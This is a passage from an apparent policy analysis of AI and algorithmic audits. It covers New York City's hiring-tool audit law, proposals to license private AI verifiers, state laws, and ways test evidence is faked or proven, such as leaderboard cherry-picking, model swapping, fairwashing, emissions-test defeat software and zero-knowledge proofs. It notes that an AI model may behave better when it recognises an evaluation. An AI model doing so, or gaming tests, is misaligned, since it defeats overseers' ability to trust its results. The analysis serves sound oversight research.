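In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

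Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance confirms that it requires no particular action after a bad result. In another of the city's invented examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The groups are tiny, but a real employer with the same ratio could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, so the employer could face a lawsuit, but someone else would have to bring it.

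Even a good ratio can mislead, because auditors leave out applicants whose race or sex they don't know. The city's first example had 250 such applicants. If 25 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the white selection rate stayed the same, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.79, just below the American four-fifths guideline. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 bias audits under the law and found that missing data could often hide a result below four-fifths.

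Local Law 144 creates little legal risk for auditors because it places its duties on employers and employment agencies. An auditor who invented the figures might be liable for fraud or breach of contract without having violated the law. The city has no list of approved auditors, but its rules exclude anyone who helped to make or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a significant financial interest in either.

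### Who decides whether the law applies

In practice, each employer decides whether its tool falls under the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. The first gives the score a weight of 40%, and experience and an interview 30% each. The second weights all three equally. Only the first needs an audit, unless the second lets the score overrule the other two factors. Yet an applicant might lose either job because of the same biased score, and outsiders can't see the weights.

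Ben Fichter, whose firm ConductorAI had audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said many employers argue that their tool falls outside New York City's AI hiring law because it doesn't entirely replace human decisions. His interview is quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). The employers' argument misreads the rules, since a tool can support a human decision and still carry the most weight. But the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge it.

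### Why a missing audit proved nothing

*Null Compliance* reports that 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. From the students' finds, the researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Eleven employers had published both.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no automated tool, or given its score too little weight to need an audit. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, may never have heard of the law, or may have posted the report where the students didn't find it. Some may have had an audit done and hidden it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the lack of a visible audit doesn't show whether the employer had to have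 one.

Nobody could calculate the compliance rate, because the number of employers the law covered was unknown. If it covered only the 18 employers that posted audits, compliance was 100%. If it covered 200 of the 391, compliance was 9%. The law may not have covered even all 18, because cautious employers sometimes publish audits they don't need. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

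The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent retail or warehouse work. Also, 124 of the employers had no New York openings at the time.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public repository for audits. They spent hundreds of hours finding reports, and noticed that employers often overwrote the previous year's audit with the new one. A repository would solve both problems, but an employer missing from it could still claim that the law doesn't apply to it. The city would therefore also need to make employers file a statement of which tools they use and why any are exempt. Failing to file would then be a violation, and investigators could check what employers filed against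 their records.

### The reward for staying silent

An employer that posts a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. The fine for not posting one is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, and the fine is unlikely. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that the city had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024.

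The published audits look like the result of such a calculation. *Null Compliance* counted 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people who had worked in the auditing industry told interviewers that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer removed a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

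None of this proves that employers hid bad results, since those with the fairest tools may also have been the most eager to have them audited. But a job seeker who reads a favourable report cannot tell how many unfavourable ones were never published.

Columbia News Service reports that the law led some employers to give up automated tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether this made hiring fairer is unknown, because their human screeners may also be biased and no law requires an audit of them.

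### What the state found when it checked the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's consumer protection department enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. DLA Piper advises employers on the law, and Timko and Schmidt's consultancy sells audits, so both have reasons to stress the risk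 of breaking it.

The 17 violations are only possible ones, and one company may account for several. But the department had drawn its 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review found these possible violations among the employers that had complied most visibly. It gives no estimate for employers that had published nothing.

The department mostly waited for complaints, and few reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. In its guidance, the city also asks people who complain for the tool's name and type, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer never told them it was using one.

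The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined, among other things, to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, and to investigate fully all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Limited resources are a real constraint, but the lack of evidence is a weak defense, because an agency that relies on a broken hotline would see little evidence of non-compliance however common it was.

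### The proposal to license private auditors

If public agencies lack the staff or skill to check AI systems, governments could license private bodies to do it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this in 2023. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes the result as "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to sell their services to the firms they oversee. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, has since argued for a similar system.

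The most detailed criticism comes from the policy researcher Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Under Fathom's plan, as he describes it, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses "independent verification organizations" to check for them. Developers choose whether to take part, and those certified by a licensed body get some protection from lawsuits. A body that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence.

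The plan has several advantages. A legislature does not need to know how to test a model to decide how much risk the public should accept. Competing bodies would have a reason to invent better and cheaper tests, and officials would have to supervise only a handful of them. Freedman also hopes that the system would keep technical findings out of politics. Scholl replies that vaccines have become political even though they are safe.

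Scholl's main objection comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crash, banks bundled loans into packages and paid government-certified credit-rating agencies to grade them. If an agency refused to give a package the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more obliging competitor, so ratings stopped matching the risks. An agency that held out would have lost business at once, whereas the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl expects licensed AI verifiers to behave the same way, doing the minimum the government requires and competing on speed and cost.

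### Can the government see a bad verifier?

Withdrawing verifiers' licences for bad outcomes works only if the outcomes appear in time. The rating agencies' mistakes eventually became public because loans defaulted. But AI catastrophes may be so rare that a careless verifier keeps a clean record for years.

Suppose a careful verifier certifies ten systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and a careless one certifies ten with a chance of 1 in 100. Over five years, the careful verifier has a 95% chance of seeing no serious accidents (0.999⁵⁰), and the careless one still has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰). A government that revoked licences only after an accident would usually leave both in place.

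The government would therefore have to wait for outcomes and also inspect the verifiers' work, for instance by retesting a sample of certified systems. That requires some of the expertise the plan was meant to let it do without. It is still less work than examining every model, so this premise holds in a weaker form.

### Would competition raise or lower standards?

Competition makes verifiers better at whatever their customers pay them for. Scholl grants that buyers often want strong oversight, just as people who buy a building don't want it to burn down. But he thinks some AI buyers would prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from a bad system would fall on other people.

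People also discussed random assignment, which the Gujarat experiment used, as a remedy for the rating agencies. Scholl objects that this removes the competition that was supposed to drive innovation. He is right about pure random assignment, which gives a verifier the same amount of work however well it does. But the government could retest some systems and assign more work to the verifiers that had missed the least. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the government instead of the developer. The shortage of skilled assessors would limit this for now.

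### Is losing the licence a credible threat?

A verifier that cares only about money will be lenient if this year's gain is greater than the expected cost:

gain from leniency > chance of losing the licence × value of the licence

Suppose a year of leniency earns a verifier an extra $2 million and its licence is worth $20 million. The threat of losing the licence deters leniency only if the chance of losing it exceeds 10%. If the loss would come ten years later and the verifier discounts future money by 10% a year, the licence is worth only about $7.7 million today, and the chance has to exceed about 26%. A penalty that would otherwise be adequate can therefore fail just because it comes late, which supports Scholl's reading of the rating agencies.

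The government may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. If one of only three licensed verifiers certifies half the industry, withdrawing its licence would leave many developers without a valid certificate and the other two verifiers with more work than they can do. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. A verifier that expects the same treatment can discount the threat further.

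Penalties smaller than revoking a licence are easier to use. A government could fine a verifier, publish its mistakes, stop it from taking new clients, or make it repeat doubtful work at its own expense. It could also arrange in advance for other bodies to take over the certificates of a verifier that closes. These measures would make revocation the last of several penalties and a more believable threat.

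Insurance could also make developers bear some of the cost before an accident happens. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that cyber insurers charge more to firms with poor security or refuse to cover them. An insurer that had to pay for AI accidents would have its own reason to distrust a lenient certificate, and could raise a developer's premium at the next renewal. But insurers use past losses to set premiums, and there have been few losses from AI. They are also unlikely to cover the whole cost of a catastrophe.

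### Who pays if the certificate is wrong?

The promise of legal protection is the least convincing part of Fathom's plan. It gives developers a reason to join, which a voluntary scheme needs. But if a hollow certificate shields a developer from lawsuits, people injured by its system may lose a claim they would have had if nobody had examined the system. In the laboratory markets described earlier, liability did far more than competition to make sellers provide what buyers needed, and this plan would weaken liability to encourage competition.

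Scholl also points out that a verifier under Fathom's plan, unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, could not penalize developers. It could only refuse or withdraw a certificate, which would cut off its own income. A better arrangement would protect only developers that gave the verifier full information, and would let victims sue the verifier if it had been negligent. Verifiers would charge more to cover that risk, and some might leave the market.

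Scholl's case against licensing is strong if developers choose their verifier, penalties come late, and officials look only at outcomes. A government could change all three conditions, so the rating agencies' record is a reason to design licensing differently rather than reject it.

### Arthur Andersen and the breast-implant certifier

Clients can punish an auditor faster than courts can. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its customers within months of the energy company's collapse in late 2001. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 for obstructing justice by destroying documents, not for approving misleading accounts. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

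Andersen's collapse shows that an auditor can be put out of business, but its clients left only after the scandal had become public and thousands of people had lost money. The collapse also reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four, which made governments more reluctant to let another one fail. Scholl contrasts Andersen with the accountants for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022. Those accountants paid a fine of just $745,000.

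People who did not hire the examiner have a harder time holding it accountable. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. Because the company went bankrupt, many women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland, which said the manufacturer had deceived it too.

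In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that, under the law of the time, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. A German patient lost her case. In France, one appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, and another held in 2021 that it had been negligent.

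A certifier can therefore follow a weak procedure faithfully, miss a fraud and owe the victims nothing. AI audit procedures are barely settled. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, list legal liability for false assurance among the ways to keep auditors independent, but they also warn that auditors who lack standard practices may face liability for risks they can't easily judge. Several of them work for BABL AI, which has carried out audits under New York's law, so they have a stake in clear rules. Their point is still sound, because vague duties can scare careful auditors out of the market and can help careless ones argue in court that nobody had specified what they should do.

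Lam and colleagues propose that auditors test against published criteria, reach a definite pass or fail, and disclose at least part of the result. A definite verdict makes it easier to show later that the auditor was wrong. New York's audits only list ratios, so their auditors can be held accountable for much less.

### What American rules do after a failure

The main American instruments differ widely in whom they cover and in what happens after a bad result. This section describes the two California bills as drafted in 2025.

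| Instrument | Who must have an audit | Who picks the auditor | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use a covered hiring tool | The employer or the tool's vendor | Nothing under this law |
| White House accord | Nobody, though six companies promised to use an auditor or evaluator | The company | No legal penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer | State penalties if the developer broke the law |
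| California SB 813 | Nobody, since developers could opt in | The developer, from approved private bodies | Loss of the certificate and its protection in court |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, since the bill concerns auditors | Whoever commissions the audit | No new penalty for the developer |

The September 2026 accord is the weakest on consequences. NPR reports that the companies also promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions. But a company could receive a bad report and change nothing. It would risk embarrassment if the report became public, and perhaps a complaint that it had misled customers.

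Months earlier, the White House had considered having intelligence officials review new models before release, though a bad review would not necessarily have blocked the release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Her objection applies more strongly to the accord, which does not require the reviewer to be a public body.

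Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audits start in 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the statute has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports, while the equivalent laws in California and New York State require no audit.

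Illinois also largely avoids the problem of null compliance. The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Revenue is much easier to check than the weight an employer privately gives to a score. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, and an official with a list of those developers can see whose audit is missing.

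LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the law as requiring each large developer to write and publish its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Much of the audit will presumably compare the company's conduct with that framework. If so, a company that promises less will pass more easily, unless the state objects to the framework itself.

The penalties are modest for companies of this size. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the largest developers. Fines for several violations could add up, and a published finding might cost a company more in lost customers than the fine. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, because lawmakers added an amendment clarifying that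 private citizens cannot sue under the law, the Daily Herald reported. If the attorney general's office is as passive as New York's consumer department was, nobody else can enforce the law in its place.

The law does give that office other sources of information. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, send monthly updates to those who use it, and report to directors every quarter. Employees can also call a state hotline, so they could tell the state about a danger that the auditor missed or the company hid.

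A future federal rule could replace the Illinois audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes how the state can accept compliance with federal requirements that are substantially equivalent or stricter. The accord should not qualify, because it is voluntary and imposes no requirements.

SB 813 resembles Fathom's plan and raises the same worry about victims' claims. Under the 2025 draft, California's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained protection in some lawsuits over injury and property damage. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's approval, but the bill depends on certifiers believing that this could happen to them.

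AB 1405 addresses the accountability of auditors themselves, which the other instruments mostly neglect. The 2025 draft would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out audits mandated by state law, and let the public report misconduct by registered auditors. As New York's hotline showed, a register does little unless someone reads the complaints and acts on them. But an injured person could at least use it to find out who signed the report and where to complain.

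## How technical test evidence is faked and what can be proved

A regulator can't punish companies for bad test results if they can make those results look good. Companies can do this in four main ways with technical evidence such as scores and records of a model's answers. They can report only the best of many attempts, test one model and deploy another, give a misleading explanation of how their model decides, or sell a product that behaves better during tests.

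### The best of 27 attempts

Every test score contains some luck, because different questions or judges would have given a slightly different result. If a company tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, it publishes the luckiest one. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest of *n* scores is then expected to be

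expected best score = true level + *c*ₙ × σ

where *c*ₙ depends only on the number of versions.

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks chatbots. Visitors type in a request, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site's operator, Arena, turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many model versions there and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4.

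As an experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points if these were the usual 95% intervals. At that level of error, the expected gains from luck alone are:

| Equally good versions tested | *c*ₙ | Expected gain in points |
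|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was only noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose the higher score can gain from noise alone.

Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper mentions a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and elsewhere one of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's variance arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from ten equal versions would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, roughly six times the one in the researchers' own experiment. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives that result if the standard deviation is about 5 points,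 which is plausible with more votes, since quadrupling the votes halves the error.

Arena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is good for users. This is partly true when the versions really differ. If their true levels have standard deviation τ and the errors in their scores have standard deviation σ, we should expect τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average to be real and the rest to be luck. That share is half when τ and σ are equal.

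Votes cast after a model's release gradually remove the luck from its score. If the model collects as many votes after release as before, and the score counts them all equally, the expected gain from luck halves. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena planned to label scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule that would make every score public and cap the number of private versions. Several of them disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But the programmer Simon Willison, who has no such stake, also complained that Arena's first reply did not address the selective publication of scores.

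Chatbot Arena measures what users like, not safety, but the same arithmetic applies to a safety test with a pass mark. Suppose a model's true safety level is 1.5 standard deviations below the mark. An honest company that tests it once has about a 7% chance of passing. A company that tests 27 equally unsafe versions has about an 85% chance that at least one will pass. A safety report is usually a single document, so later data won't correct the result the way new votes can on Chatbot Arena.

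### Testing one model and deploying another

A company may have a financial reason to sell a different model from the one it tested. South, Camuto and colleagues point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) that a high-performing system can cost more to run, so a provider can save money by quietly giving customers a cheaper one.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, but users found it worse than lower-ranked models. A press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, relays TechCrunch's suggestion that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". According to Singh and colleagues, Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that a ranked model was the one the public could use.

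A report that falsely identifies the tested model as the released one is counterfeit. A report that names the tested version correctly is still hollow as assurance about the product if readers wrongly assume that version is the one on sale. The two versions may also differ without any intent to deceive. Brundage and colleagues warn that routine updates can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

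### Fairwashing

People who cannot look inside a model often ask the company to explain its decisions. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values, and shows how misleading explanations can create that impression. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that unjustifiably favours one demographic group. The bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, without mentioning that they would also have got it if they had belonged to the favoured group.

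Aïvodji and colleagues trained a complicated model to predict from census data who earned more than $50,000 a year, and treated it as a company's secret model. They then searched for short lists of if-then rules that mostly agreed with its predictions but looked fairer. They measured unfairness as the gap between the two sexes:

unfairness = |P(predicted high earner | man) − P(predicted high earner | woman)|

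The secret model had an unfairness of 0.13. The best list of rules agreed with the model for 90.8% of people but had an unfairness of only 0.058, so an auditor who examined the rules instead of the model would see less than half of the real gap. The trick worked less well on a second dataset, about criminal reoffending. The best list showed a gap between racial groups of 0.08, compared with the model's 0.17, but agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time, so an auditor would have a better chance of noticing that the two differed.

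Explanations of single decisions were even easier to fake. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the model had rejected and where it was unfair among people similar to them. When the researchers put the most weight on fairness, they found a list of rules for every one of these women that gave the same decision and had no measured unfairness. A fair-looking explanation of one decision is therefore almost no evidence that the model is fair.

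An auditor can defend against this by running the model and measuring the gap directly. If that isn't possible, the auditor can at least compare the explanation with the model's decisions about new people. Aïvodji and colleagues found that agreement tended to be slightly lower outside the group they had used to build the rules. Their experiment shows that fairwashing is possible, but it doesn't show how many companies do it.

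### Volkswagen's emissions software

Every vehicle sold in the United States needs an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certificate showing that it meets emission standards, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles there, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised the official test. The software turned on the full emission controls only during testing, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which harm health.

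Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs precisely matched the conditions of the federal procedure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The fixed procedure made results comparable between cars but also made the test easy to recognise.

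Repeating a test can expose a lucky score, but more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed this fraud, because the cars would have passed every time. For any car with such software, the certificate was almost no evidence about pollution on the road (its likelihood ratio was close to 1). In September 2015, a week after its first violation notice, EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its oversight. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

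An AI model that can recognise an evaluation may also behave better during it than in ordinary use, even if no developer intended this.

### Telling fakery from honest error

A misleading score may have nothing to do with fraud. *Auditing the Audit*, a 2026 paper for the ICML conference, names five classes of error that can silently change or reverse the conclusions of audits that check whether a benchmark is valid:

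- The auditor's program is supposed to alter the test questions but leaves them unchanged, so a model looks as if it copes well with the alterations.
- The program that extracts a model's answer from its text picks out the wrong part.
- The program's scoring does not follow the benchmark's own method.
- The auditor estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, but mixes up which results belong together.
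- The auditor uses a measure that does not suit that type of benchmark.

The paper reports a small case study that applied its audit to five safety benchmarks on two models. None of the ten benchmark-model combinations passed all six checks well enough to count as confirmation. The paper proposes the checks as a reason to withhold doubtful results, not as a new way to rank models.

Other work suggests that grading errors are common. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from tests of how well models use software tools and disagreed with the automatic grader on 92 (18.5%). *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* identified 57 ways in which 26 popular benchmarks could go wrong.

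The difference between fakery and error is intent, which outsiders can rarely observe. Mistakes that mostly favour the company are limited evidence of fakery. Honest errors should go both ways if all results are checked equally, but a company will probably search for a bug when a safety score is surprisingly bad and may simply publish one that is surprisingly good. The remaining errors will then mostly favour the company even if nobody lied. Deciding which checks to make before seeing the score would reduce this bias.

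### Committing to a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A company can commit to them by publishing a hash, a short string calculated from the weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find different weights that produce the same one. The company therefore cannot switch models later and claim it had committed to the new one all along.

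To use a commitment, the company publishes a hash of the model's weights before the test, and the evaluator confirms that the tested model matches it. Later, someone with access to the deployed model calculates its hash. If the two hashes match, the weights are the same. The relying party has to trust the hash function and the people who calculated the hashes, including that they checked the model customers use. Hashing takes little computing time. A 26-gigabyte model (13 billion weights at two bytes each) would take under a minute on a computer that hashes half a gigabyte per second.

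Commitments could also help with outdated audits. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. A certificate that named a hash of the model's weights could lapse whenever the hash changed, but it would also lapse after harmless updates and stay valid after changes outside the weights. For example, the safeguards that OpenAI changed after AISI tested GPT-5.5 could include filters and instructions, so the commitment would need to cover those too.

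A public register of commitments would make it harder for a company to publish only the best of 27 attempts. If the company had to register each version before testing it, readers could count the attempts. This works only if the company does not already have the test questions. Otherwise, it could test all 27 versions privately and register only the best one.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

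Comparing hashes requires access to the weights, which companies guard closely. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this with a piece of data that convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true.

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set out how this works for language models. The company publishes the model's architecture *A* (the layout of its calculations) and a commitment to its private weights *W*. For an input *x* and output *y*, it also produces a proof. The reader runs a checking program, which accepts exactly when

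there are weights *W* that match the commitment, and *A* with weights *W* turns *x* into *y*.

South and colleagues extended this from single answers to whole tests. Suppose a test has *N* questions with correct answers *y*ᵢ, and the model's answers are *f*(*x*ᵢ, *W*). A company might claim a certain average error:

average error = (1/*N*) Σ |*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ, *W*)|

The company proves that each answer came from the weights it committed to, and can also prove that it calculated the average correctly. A company that invented its score could not produce a valid proof.

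The company can publish the proofs for all the answers or only a proof of the final score. With all the answers, an outsider can calculate other results, such as whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with Black women than with white men. A proof of the final score alone keeps the answers secret, but a good average could hide that problem. It also requires someone to check the scoring code, since a proof that the code ran correctly is valid even if the code contains a mistake.

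Customers can use the same method to catch a company that switches models after the test. They pick an answer they have received and challenge the company to prove that it came from the committed weights. If the company uses a cheaper model for a share *q* of requests, and customers challenge *k* answers at random, then

chance of catching at least one substitution = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If the company substitutes a cheaper model for 10% of requests, 22 challenges give customers a 90% chance of catching it. If it does so for 1%, they need about 230 challenges for the same chance. These figures assume that the model the company committed to would have answered each of the substituted requests differently. South and colleagues suggest that the company can send its answer at once and the proof later, so customers don't have to wait.

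The proofs take a lot of computation to produce. Gong and colleagues report that the zkLLM system takes just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, while another system, zkGPT, takes about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. At 15 minutes per proof, a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about ten days on one machine. Longer answers require more computation. In South and colleagues' system, each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes needs its own proof, although many machines can work on the proofs at once. Checking a finished proof is much easier, and zkLLM's proofs are only about 200 kilobytes.

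Readers must trust the mathematics of the proof system and the software that translates the model into a form the system can handle. The software usually rounds the model's numbers, so the model in the proof may differ slightly from the one customers use. Readers must also know exactly what the proof covers. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can produce valid proofs while doing far less computation than the model's advertised size suggests. The outputs still come from the committed weights, so this undermines claims about the model's size more than claims about its test score.

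A working system may also provide a weaker guarantee than its design describes. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes how banks can prove fair-lending statistics to a supervisor. The design includes a separate commitment to the lending model's weights, but the existing version lacks it. The supervisor can confirm that some set of weights produced the statistic and that the proof fits the verification key it holds, but cannot independently check those weights against weights the bank discloses separately.

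### Running the test in attested hardware

Some chips have a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Before a test starts, the chip hashes the program and the weights in this area. After the test, it signs a statement, called an attestation, that links those hashes to the result. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so a reader can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

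If the chip is secure, a valid attestation shows that a particular test program ran on a particular model and produced a particular score. Anyone relying on it has to trust the manufacturer, its handling of the keys and the chip's resistance to attack. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of such chips, and the company with a motive to cheat may have the chip in its own building. Someone independent also has to read the test program, because the chip signs the result even if the test is badly written.

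Gong and colleagues list attested hardware among the alternatives to zero-knowledge proofs. Its main advantage is speed. The chip runs the model more or less normally instead of proving each calculation mathematically, so it should need far less extra computation. It can also keep both the test questions and the model's weights secret. In South and colleagues' system the questions are public, so a company could train its model on them. A protected chip could receive the questions from the evaluator and the weights from the company without showing either to the other side, which would give evaluators some of the privacy they need.

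The choice between secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs depends mainly on whom the buyer trusts. A buyer who trusts a chip maker can have a large model tested fairly quickly. One who trusts no manufacturer has to pay for zero-knowledge proofs, which for now are practical only for smaller models.

### A valid proof of the wrong test

All four ways of misleading people can survive a valid proof that a model achieved its score:

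| Way of misleading | Why the proof can still be valid | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the best of many attempts | The lucky score is genuine | A register of all attempts, or a new test of the chosen version |
| Deploying another model | The proof covers only the tested model | Random challenges to later answers |
| Fairwashing | The company proves that the explanation is fair, not the model | A proof about the model's own decisions |
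| Behaving differently when tested | The same weights produce both kinds of behaviour | Tests that resemble ordinary use |

Even a company that does none of these things can prove an excellent score on a test that has little to do with safety. Many benchmarks are like this. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found that only half of benchmarks come with a justification that they measure what they should.

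How much a proof helps a buyer therefore depends on how good the test is. In the earlier example, companies turned half of the good auditor's failures into passes, which cut a buyer's confidence after a pass from 83% to 62%. Requiring companies to prove their results would bring it back to 83%. If companies did the same with the hollow audit, requiring proof would raise the buyer's confidence only from about 50.5% to 51%.

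A proof can be designed to give the supervisor some control over the test. In *ZK-SR117*'s design, the supervisor supplies a random number that determines which of the bank's records go into the calculation, so the bank cannot pick favourable ones. The supervisor also agrees the pass marks with the bank. But the random number selects only from data the bank has already committed to. If the bank left out the applicants it treated worst, or the supervisor agreed to a lenient pass mark, the bank could be discriminating even if every proof was valid.

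## Whether institutions are easier to imitate than technical artefacts

In the bank example, the proof is valid and the problem lies with the people around it. Cases like this suggest that technical artefacts are hard to fake and political institutions are easy to fake. A technical artefact is something people make and can test directly to see whether it works, such as a model, a test log or a proof. A political institution is a body or rule, such as a regulator, a court or an oversight board, that works only through how people behave under it.

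### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can test directly, and as often as they like, whether an artefact does what it is for.
2. Whether an institution does what it is for depends on how its members will act when acting well costs them something.
3. An institution's outward form, such as a charter, a board or a logo, is public and cheap to copy.
4. An imitation institution can therefore pass inspection for longer than an imitation device.

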